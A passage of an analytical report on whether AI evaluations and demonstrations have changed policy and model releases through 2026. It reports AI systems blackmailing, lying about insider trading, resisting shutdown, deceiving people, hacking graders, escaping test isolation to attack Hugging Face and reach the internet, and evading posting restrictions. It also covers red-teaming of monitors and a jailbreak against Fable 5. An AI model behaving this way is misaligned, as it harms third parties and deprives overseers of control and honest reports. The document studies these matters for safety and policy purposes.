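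Whether it is reassuring when a model's bad behaviour disappears depends on why it disappears, so METR's position can be refuted even though it takes comfort from bad behaviour and might worry about good behaviour. If a developer trained a model until its monitors stopped raising alarms, the model may only have learned to avoid the monitors. Better evidence would have to come from how the developer trained the model and how the model behaved inside the company, which METR says a traditional pre-release test can't show.

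### After "the model can't do it"

As late as November 2025, METR could still rely mainly on a model's limited abilities when arguing that the model posed little risk. It had already concluded that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous by automating AI research or by letting a model replicate on its own, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max looked like such an improvement. In June 2026 METR still thought that models' limited abilities did more than their alignment to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control, but it expected alignment to matter more as models improved.

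Developers had already stopped relying on this argument for biological weapons. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards. They couldn't prove the models were dangerous, but they couldn't rule it out, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Their case for release then depended on the safeguards working.

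METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divides the assessment into three parts. The first is alignment, which covers what a developer's internal incidents reveal and whether training may have hidden signs of something worse. The second is control, which covers whether AI agents inside the company could cause serious harm without being caught. The third is how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. A developer can therefore argue that its model wouldn't cause a catastrophe, or that someone would catch it if it tried.

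One advantage of testing control is that people can play the part of a misbehaving model, and they have no reason to hide their abilities from the testers. In 2026 METR staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring systems and another three on OpenAI's, with help from a researcher at another organisation, and found new weaknesses in both. But if they had found none, that wouldn't have proved the systems secure, because a cleverer attacker or a more capable model might still have succeeded.

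Research speed is harder to measure with a fixed set of tasks. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks over ten business days to find out whether AI was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic. One task was a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR did not try to check whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds or judge its alignment.

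Between August and October METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, using internal test scores, data on how the company trains its AI, and interviews with staff. Its best guess, as Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on easily measured tasks. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is two years of progress in one year, and in August the company had said it didn't believe its models had reached it. METR's range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, so Anthropic could have been below the threshold or above it. Cotra, in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed it.

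## Do demonstrations persuade people who were not already worried?

METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier is a measurement. It gives an amount and a range, and people can argue about whether that amount is above a threshold. A demonstration supports the smaller claim that a dangerous ability or behaviour exists. One good example is enough for that, however long the researchers had to look for it, but it doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs or under what conditions.

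Governments often tighten safety rules after a disaster. People who build demonstrations hope that a vivid example in a laboratory might alarm officials just as much without hurting anyone. This only helps if it persuades officials who still doubt the danger.

### The insider-trading bot

At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, members of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce showed a demonstration by Apollo Research. The BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers* reports that GPT-4 played a trader at a made-up investment company. Employees told it that the company was struggling and gave it a secret tip about a merger. They also told it that trading on such a tip was illegal, and it acknowledged that it should not do so. After another message about the company's troubles, it made the trade anyway. When asked, it denied having used inside information.

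The researchers said the behaviour occurred consistently when they repeated the test, but they had searched for that scenario, and Hobbhahn said it had been "hard-ish to find". He thought models would behave better in most situations, and described the lie as more of an accident than a plot.

Apollo Research (2024) later listed some of the people who cited the result. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who was already worried about catastrophe, cited it in a statement for a US Senate forum. Gary Gensler, who then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, also cited it. Gensler is the more interesting case because the demonstration concerned insider trading, a crime his agency was already responsible for policing. OpenAI was not very surprised by the result, according to Hobbhahn.

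The clearest decision that followed was a small one by the UK AI Safety Institute, which hired Apollo to build tests for deception. Apollo was already a partner of the taskforce, so it might have got the contract anyway.

### Blackmail in a made-up company

Anthropic's best-known demonstration came out with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model worked as an assistant at a fictional company, where emails showed that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. In most runs it threatened to reveal the affair. As Fortune (2025) reported at the time, the scenario left the model only two real options, accepting replacement or trying blackmail.

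Anthropic then ran a similar test on 16 models from several companies. According to a June report in Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another version, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", the models could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

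A figure like 96% applies only to one scenario that the researchers had shaped, though it can be mistaken for a measurement of how often models blackmail people in general. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, complained about this in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*. He said the researchers had revised their prompt more than 200 times to get the result, which he attributed to the model following instructions.

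A simple calculation shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose that only 1 in 100 scenarios would lead a model to blackmail someone. If researchers try 200 scenarios at random, the chance that they find at least one is:

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

If a model resorts to blackmail nearly every time researchers run one scenario, they can truthfully report a rate of 96%, even though the rate across all the scenarios they tried is about 1%. Researchers who adjust each attempt based on the last would find such a scenario even faster.

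The result still shows that the behaviour wasn't a quirk of Anthropic's training, because models from five companies did the same. None of the companies had trained it out of their models.

The blackmail demonstration also reached Congress quickly. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025), Anthropic's head of policy described it to a House committee on competition with China. He asked for more federal capacity to test for such behaviour, but his first recommendation was stricter controls on chip exports. He argued that America could manage this kind of risk at home but not in China. Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, asked whether he should worry about an AI system using his bank details against him. Clark said no, because companies were publishing the research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Dunn replied to Clark's reassurances, "I'm not sure I feel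 a lot better".

The demonstration unsettled at least one politician outside the field, but it is hard to find a government decision that came from it. The federal testing centre that Clark wanted to strengthen still had no permanent head in 2026. At the same hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, used a film clip about a rogue AI army to illustrate the danger and announced that he was working on a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values.

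The most definite consequence was at Anthropic, which said in May 2026 that it had found out why Claude resorted to blackmail and had fixed the problem (Fortune, 2026). The company was acting on its own test, which didn't require persuading an outsider.

### Models that kept working

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested whether models would let a shutdown interrupt their work. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the design. The researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and a model had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, they warned the model that running the command again would trigger a script to shut it down. If it still answered later questions, they counted it as resisting. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

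The researchers also varied the instructions to find out what the behaviour depended on. When they told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they told it to put shutdown above every other instruction.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team then gave three leading models clearer instructions. The resistance disappeared when the team explained that the way to shut down was to carry on running the command. It also disappeared when the team explained that the reason for the shutdown was to replace the model with a more capable system. A model with a drive to survive would have had more reason to resist after learning that, so confusion about the instructions seems a better explanation.

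Thorstad, a philosopher who is sceptical of arguments for existential risk, accepts that some future models will probably resist shutdown in some situations. But he thinks these results are weak evidence about whether those models would resist when doing so would cause a catastrophe. The models were doing maths, nothing harmful was at stake, and most of the cases of resistance came from Grok 4.

Twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had already made a broader complaint in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), which compared research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe delighted people by signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Another researcher then recorded every exchange with his own chimp and found that its trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

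Summerfield and colleagues interpreted the shutdown tests as showing a model that had to choose between two instructions, to answer the questions and to stop. A model might waver in the same way if someone told it to recommend one dessert and then mentioned that another was better, and nobody would treat that as a threat to humanity. They also pointed out that the Apollo researchers called the trading example only an existence proof, but other people often cite such results as stronger evidence than they are.

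They didn't rule out scheming, and said they wanted better experiments because they took the risk seriously. Their own institute grew out of the taskforce that had shown the trading bot at Bletchley, which was the kind of demonstration they were criticising.

The shutdown tests got press attention, but no law or company decision clearly followed. Fortune (2025) discussed a shutdown test together with the blackmail result. It defended companies that publish such findings but warned that scary headlines about evil AI weren't much use. The most useful response was probably DeepMind's experiment, which made the original result less alarming.

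### Showing officials a danger they already know

In April 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security held a closed-door demonstration for members of both parties. According to the committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), researchers from a Department of Homeland Security counterterrorism centre showed members and staff AI models without their safety guardrails. The researchers reported that extremists were increasingly turning to such models.

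This demonstration is harder to call contrived because people already use these models. The committee also didn't have to accept any new theory about AI, because its job already includes worrying about terrorists. But a live demonstration can't show that extremists are using the models more than before, or that the models make an attack more likely to succeed, because those claims require counts and comparisons.

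An earlier demonstration about biological weapons had the same advantage. In 2023 Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. According to Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, ChatGPT gave accurate instructions and outlined which raw materials to buy. Esvelt put the unassembled pieces into test tubes. Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, took them to a White House briefing in a box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube (Bloomberg Law, *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession*, 2024).

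The test tubes are the strongest candidate for a demonstration that changed policy. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI contained several provisions on biological risk, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found their inclusion surprising enough to explain in a separate article. But Esvelt had been warning lawmakers about synthetic biology for years, and officials may have planned the provisions anyway. An expert had also asked the chatbot the questions, so the demonstration couldn't show the most important thing, which was how much the chatbot would have helped a beginner who already had a search engine.

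Other groups have taken demonstrations to politicians. *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* describes how the nonprofit CivAI gave about two dozen private showings to lawmakers' offices, national security officials and congressional committees. Its app, which the public can't use, shows an AI model giving practical advice for laboratory work. CivAI has also presented to NIST staff and to a group of state lawmakers studying AI regulation, according to Pluribus News. Some of these people were already working on AI policy, so their interest doesn't show that the demonstrations can persuade people who weren't.

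The same problem affects an exhibition that the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, held in a House office building in February 2025. Teams from 14 universities showed congressional staff and one congressman AI tools that designed new viruses or faked people's voices. The group said in *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* that it was confident the exhibition would help motivate Congress to pass legislation. Eighteen months later, members of Congress were still calling for federal guardrails.

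One team at the exhibition showed a medical chatbot that obeyed an instruction to cut costs only when it was under evaluation. The response they remembered best was "that's terrifying". They had chosen not to demonstrate blackmail because they wanted something that would work every time in front of an audience, and even the chatbot needed a very careful prompt. This was sensible for a live show, but it meant that the audience saw the behaviour every time and could not tell how rare it might be elsewhere.

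### Who finds automated research frightening?

People disagree about which AI abilities alarm outsiders. Daniel Eth disputed the claim in Ngo's *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* (2024) that tests of automated AI research worry only people who already believe in the danger. He thought many people dismiss the risk because it sounds like science fiction, and that it would seem less far-fetched if AI systems were visibly doing AI research. People could accept that AI will automate research and still think this is safe, but Eth expected most not to separate the two questions. He agreed with Ngo that demonstrations might be more useful than evaluations.

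Eth's evidence was a television presenter's reaction in an interview with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, which is very little evidence. The 2025 hearing gives him some more support. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, didn't need a frightening scenario to raise the prospect of AI systems doing their own research and development. But he asked about it as a source of strategic surprise, in a hearing about winning a race with China. Someone alarmed by automated research could conclude that their own country should automate it first.

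Clark had drawn a similar lesson from the blackmail result when he used it to support export controls. This is a problem for the idea that demonstrations replace accidents, because campaigners who choose what an audience sees still can't control what it decides to do about it.

One critic of evaluations used two deliberately unrealistic examples to explain why people can look at the same result and still disagree. In the first, a model is only a table of stored answers, which happens to include the right answer to every question in a test about biological weapons. The model would look dangerous, but it couldn't answer any other question. In the second, a dangerous model recognises the test and passes every question to a harmless component, so it would look safe. In both cases, people can interpret the result only by making assumptions about how the model would behave outside the test.

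The critic concluded that experiments won't settle most big disagreements about AI risk unless people also state and defend their theories. The blackmail result fits this conclusion well. Sacks thought models carry out the instructions implied by a scenario, so he interpreted the result as obedience, while people who expect AI systems to protect themselves interpreted it as an early sign of what they feared.

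That goes too far if it means that nothing can persuade anyone. DeepMind's clearer instructions produced a result that one explanation of the shutdown tests predicted much better than the other. Demonstrations could persuade more sceptics if researchers first asked them what result would surprise them, then ran a test that could produce it.

Sceptics may also distrust whoever shows them the result. In October 2025 Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulations that suited it (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The accusation is easy to make, whether or not it is fair, because Anthropic both sells the models and publishes the warnings.

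### What happens when people read about the danger

There is very little experimental evidence on this question. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, before most of these demonstrations existed. It reports that the American public is consistently more concerned than excited about AI, and that most people favour regulation. Much of the public may therefore already be worried about AI, though people can worry about losing their jobs without thinking about AI takeover.

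Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They gave 97 American adults excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI, and asked for their opinions before and after. The readers came to see AI's effect on society less positively. The evidence for this change was very strong: the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not. The readers also lost some confidence that testing could make AI safe, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to win support for more tests by frightening people.

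The result was inconclusive for opinions on whether humans might lose control of AI, which the blackmail and shutdown demonstrations bear on most directly. The questions on that topic and on testing were also different before and after, so part of any apparent change could have come from the questions. Since everyone in this group read all the articles, the experiment can't show the effect of any single example.

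Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI, some of which described AI systems in human terms. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. Summerfield and colleagues had objected, with good scientific reason, to papers that describe models as "willing" to do harm or as "pretending". But this experiment gives no sign that such language is what frightens the public, although nobody in the neutral groups read about anything as dramatic as blackmail.

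Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with officials. The campaign group ControlAI gives an informal account in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. It found that most of the British parliamentary staff it spoke to had little or no familiarity with AI, and that lawmakers were glad of the chance to ask basic questions. If lawmakers welcome an ordinary briefing this much, it is hard to tell how much a demonstration adds. A fair test would give some offices a briefing with a demonstration and others an equally long briefing without one, and check months later what each had done.

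### "Not yet"

Some people worry that demonstrations make listeners complacent. Honest researchers have to explain that nobody is in danger yet, and the audience may remember mainly that. In 2023 Hobbhahn said it was "a little bit soothing" that the trading scenario had been hard to find. Clark told Congress that people were not yet seeing blackmail by AI in the real world. In 2026 Sacks used the same fact against the blackmail study, saying that a year had passed without a single example outside the laboratory.

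Hobbhahn and Clark were right to include the caveat, because omitting it would have misled people and critics would soon have noticed. But someone who hears several times that a danger hasn't arrived may stop checking whether it has. In 2023 Hobbhahn said the model's deception wasn't strategic in any sense. In June 2025 he told Fortune about "a very strategic kind of deception" and about users who complained that models lied to them. A politician who lost interest after Bletchley would have missed the change.

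Showing the same scenario with several generations of models can reduce this problem, because the audience sees a trend. This works badly once a scenario is famous, because developers can train their models to behave well in it and newer models may recognise it as a test.

Reports of real accidents don't need a caveat about laboratory conditions. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked into other companies' systems. The incidents harmed real victims, though they don't refute what Sacks said, because they didn't involve blackmail. Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that 29 House Democrats wrote to the companies within two weeks of Anthropic's disclosure. The letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, called for hearings, a full investigation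 and federal guardrails.

That response was much more organised than Dunn's question about his bank details, but it was still only a set of letters from members of the minority party, who couldn't call hearings by themselves. Some of them may have understood the incidents faster because they had already heard about the blackmail and shutdown tests. If so, part of the demonstrations' effect was delayed, and interviews with the signers might show how much.

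## Have test results ever delayed, restricted or cancelled a model?

OpenAI and Anthropic could delay or withdraw a model whenever they chose, while the members of Congress who wrote to them in the summer of 2026 could only ask them to act. Early that year, one writer claimed that no external evaluation had ever blocked, postponed or constrained a model. That was close to the truth at the time, but it stopped being true in June 2026.

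These are the main cases since May 2025 in which a test or an accident changed how a developer trained or released a model:

| Model | Date | Test | Who ran it | Result | Decision | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Help with biological weapons | Anthropic | Couldn't show that the risk was low | Release with level 3 safeguards | Anthropic still promises to keep them |
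| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Help with biological weapons | OpenAI | Couldn't rule out serious help to a beginner | First "High" rating in biology, release with extra safeguards | Later models got the same treatment |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | July 2025 | Extra safety tests | OpenAI | None yet | OpenAI postponed the release | Less than four weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Finding security flaws | Anthropic | Very capable | Access for selected partners only | About two months, until a version with more safeguards |
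| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Getting round its safeguards | Amazon | One method worked | US export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | June 2026 | Government preview | US government | Not public | Access for approved customers first | Until July |
| OpenAI models in training | July 2026 | A hacking test that went wrong | OpenAI | AI agents attacked another company | Pause in one kind of training | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run |
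| GPT-6 Astra | August 2026 | Hacking ability | OpenAI | Couldn't rule out a "Critical" rating, then confirmed it | Slower development and release | 27 days |
| OpenAI's most capable models | September 2026 | None (an accident in training) | – | A model reached the internet | Halt to training and testing | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Alignment | OpenAI | Below OpenAI's standard | OpenAI shelved the model | Still shelved in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra came out |

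### Extra safeguards in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help with biological weapons.

OpenAI reached the same point that summer. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced stronger safeguards and more testing in June 2025, as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology in its Preparedness Framework. The first release it treated as High was ChatGPT agent, which can use a web browser and other tools for a user. OpenAI took the precautions even though it had no definite evidence that the agent could help a beginner cause serious biological harm.

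Both companies acted on their own tests and kept promises they had published earlier. These two cases would refute the claim about outside tests if it also covered internal ones. But neither company had to give up a release, because both had the safeguards ready.

OpenAI did postpone a release that July, of a model whose weights anyone would be able to download. The release had already been delayed once and was due the following week, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company needed time for more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The model came out in early August.

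OpenAI had not finished the tests, so no bad result caused that delay. But it is one of the few delays that outsiders can measure, because OpenAI had said when the model would come out. Companies seldom do this for their main models, so it is usually hard to tell whether testing delayed a release or took up time the company had already set aside for it.

The outside test most likely to have made a difference before 2026 also involved Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research found that an early version schemed and deceived so often that it advised Anthropic not to release it, even to Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem in the version it released. But it was still developing the model when Apollo tested it, and might have fixed the problem without Apollo's advice.

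### When the government stepped in

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in government and industry. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws, and according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the limited release let organisations that maintain critical infrastructure find and fix flaws in their own systems. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against misuse, to customers worldwide.

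Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its own teams, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had already spent thousands of hours in total trying to get round those safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on a very broad range of forbidden requests. Then researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells Anthropic's models, found a method that worked on some of those requests.

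Three days after the launch, the US government used export controls to ban foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. It said the demonstration it saw had turned up only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Officials may have had further reasons. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a report that the government suspected a group linked to China of using the same method, which Anthropic disputed. It isn't clear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

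The two sets of test results are compatible, because a long search can fail to find a universal jailbreak while a narrow one still exists. Amazon's success proved that a narrow one existed. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much a narrow jailbreak matters, and nobody had written down an answer in advance.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the end of the export controls on 30 June, and customers had the model back the next day. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. The new version also blocked more harmless requests, and some users complained that it would not answer basic questions about biology.

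While Fable 5 was off the market, the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. Altman told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer" during this preview. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Worries about cybersecurity prompted the request, but officials published no test result, so outsiders can't tell whether one contributed to it. OpenAI released the model more widely in July.

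### Releases that went ahead

Companies have released other models before all the tests were done or the results were published. On the day it launched GPT-4, OpenAI said that ARC still needed to test the final version. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Google may well have finished its tests before the release, but people were using the model before any outsider could read the results.

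Worrying results haven't always stopped a release. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it also published the finding that the model would blackmail an engineer in a test. The release was defensible because the test scenario was contrived.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated so often in METR's tests, is a more troubling case. The cheating looked more serious after OpenAI later gave the model very hard or impossible hacking tasks in a simulation, where it could attack the systems around the test instead of doing the task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests when run without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

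OpenAI only thought of this test after a real accident.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well a group of AI agents could hack. The agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They had no instructions to attack it. According to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the agents acted as a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei thought the economic damage was minimal.

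An evaluation caused the accident, but its score had little effect on what happened next. OpenAI ran the evaluation to find out what the agents could do when told to hack, but instead learned what they would do without being told to.

OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon let some of these jobs resume under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model gets rewards for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, and did smaller runs in the meantime to see how the models behaved.

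OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the slowdown on 18 August. By then OpenAI had extended its monitoring to every training run and test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of an important security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a small if-then commitment, and it is much easier to apply than a threshold for a whole model because it concerns something the model has just done.

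Anthropic's models had also got into outside systems during tests, but the company came to the opposite conclusion about slowing down. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, it argued that it wouldn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. It also pointed out that neither company was stopping.

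### The first "Critical" model

OpenAI had another reason for slowing down besides the accident. On 7 August it had announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

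OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits it to having adequate safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI therefore paused all work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity.

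The results of further tests were unusually clear. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical.

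Anthropic had spent more than nine months without settling the equivalent question about biological weapons. The cybersecurity question was probably easier to settle because testers can let a model carry out a complete attack on an isolated computer, but can't let it help someone release a pathogen. Cybersecurity was the area where the 2023 plan was most likely to produce a clear alarm.

But the alarm didn't lead to a long pause. In the same announcement, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and two days later it launched the model as GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the model went first to a limited set of organisations, and paying subscribers were due to get it within days. OpenAI restricted the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

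OpenAI's figures show how much judgement went into "good enough". In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests about hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had the same independent chance of succeeding, someone who tried ten times would get past the refusals at least once with a probability of:

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and bans accounts, so the true chance of getting dangerous help could be much lower. Still, the policy sets no numerical target for the safeguards as a whole. OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can accept or reject the advice of the company's internal safety group. OpenAI decided that the model was safe to release 25 days after saying that it might be Critical.

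OpenAI complied with its policy, which required safeguards but not a pause of any particular length. The company was already rewriting the policy, most of which dated from 2023.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In October 2023 Amodei said that a pause didn't make much sense to him. In September 2026 he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work has time to keep up.

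Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have been a mistake, because there was no good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Karnofsky had made a similar comparison with lab mice. Amodei now considers current models an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

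Two things had changed Amodei's mind about slowing down. The first was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither was a test score that crossed a threshold, although METR had investigated the incident and Amodei drew on its findings.

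He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the access of an employee, which Anthropic promised to do straight away.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

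The only step Anthropic took alone doesn't slow the company down. This is consistent with its reasons in February for dropping the promise to pause. The essay offers a way for companies to slow down together, which requires Anthropic's competitors and the US government to cooperate.

Competitors at least said they would. In August, the leading companies had already signed a joint letter about pacing. Altman agreed with the essay and said OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, also endorsed the essay, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them would do nothing about accidents like the one in July, which happened inside OpenAI before any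 release.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed the idea of a slowdown but objected to Amodei being the one to propose it. Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. Karpf didn't think such a company should help decide how its own industry is policed, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. This is a better reason for having somebody else set the limits than for having none, and Karpf agreed that an unregulated race would be the worst outcome.

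By December Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had gone further and proposed common standards under which every company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards when its models were about to pass a set level of capability. The proposal is very close to the if-then commitments of 2023, except that it would apply to every company. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that they left open how the standards would be enforced. OpenAI wants to base the levels partly on how well a model predicts text, which its chief scientist admits is hard to compare between companies.

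### A model that OpenAI shelved

On 20 September, about a week after Amodei's essay, a research model in training at OpenAI got round its isolation and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. GPT-6 Astra had never tried to attack the surrounding systems in the simulation that OpenAI built after the July accident, but that didn't show that the company had solved the problem for later models.

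On 28 September OpenAI confirmed it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

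IT Brief New Zealand describes an earlier internal test at OpenAI in which a model built for long tasks was supposed to report its results only on the company's internal chat system. The model spent about an hour looking for a way round its restrictions, found one, and posted the results on a public website. Previous models had given up. OpenAI later restored limited internal use of the model.

GPT-6.1 Astra seems to be the first leading model that a developer is publicly known to have shelved because of an alignment evaluation. The 2023 policies relied almost entirely on capability thresholds instead. Hubinger's doubts about alignment tests concerned models that pass them. A model that openly deceives people or exceeds its permissions in a test still gives its developer real evidence of a problem.

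GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, about seven weeks later. OpenAI reported that it did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. OpenAI therefore held back one version, then released the next even though it did worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting obstacles.

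OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the same week, sets a procedure for some of these decisions. A model must now pass one safety review before OpenAI's staff use it for practical work and another before public release. OpenAI also requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. This moves part of the burden of proof onto the people who want to go ahead, as Barnett and Thiergart wanted, but people at OpenAI still judge whether the argument is good enough.

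### What made them stop

Six of the ten decisions in the table followed tests that a developer ran or planned on its own model. Two followed accidents, and two came from outside the company.

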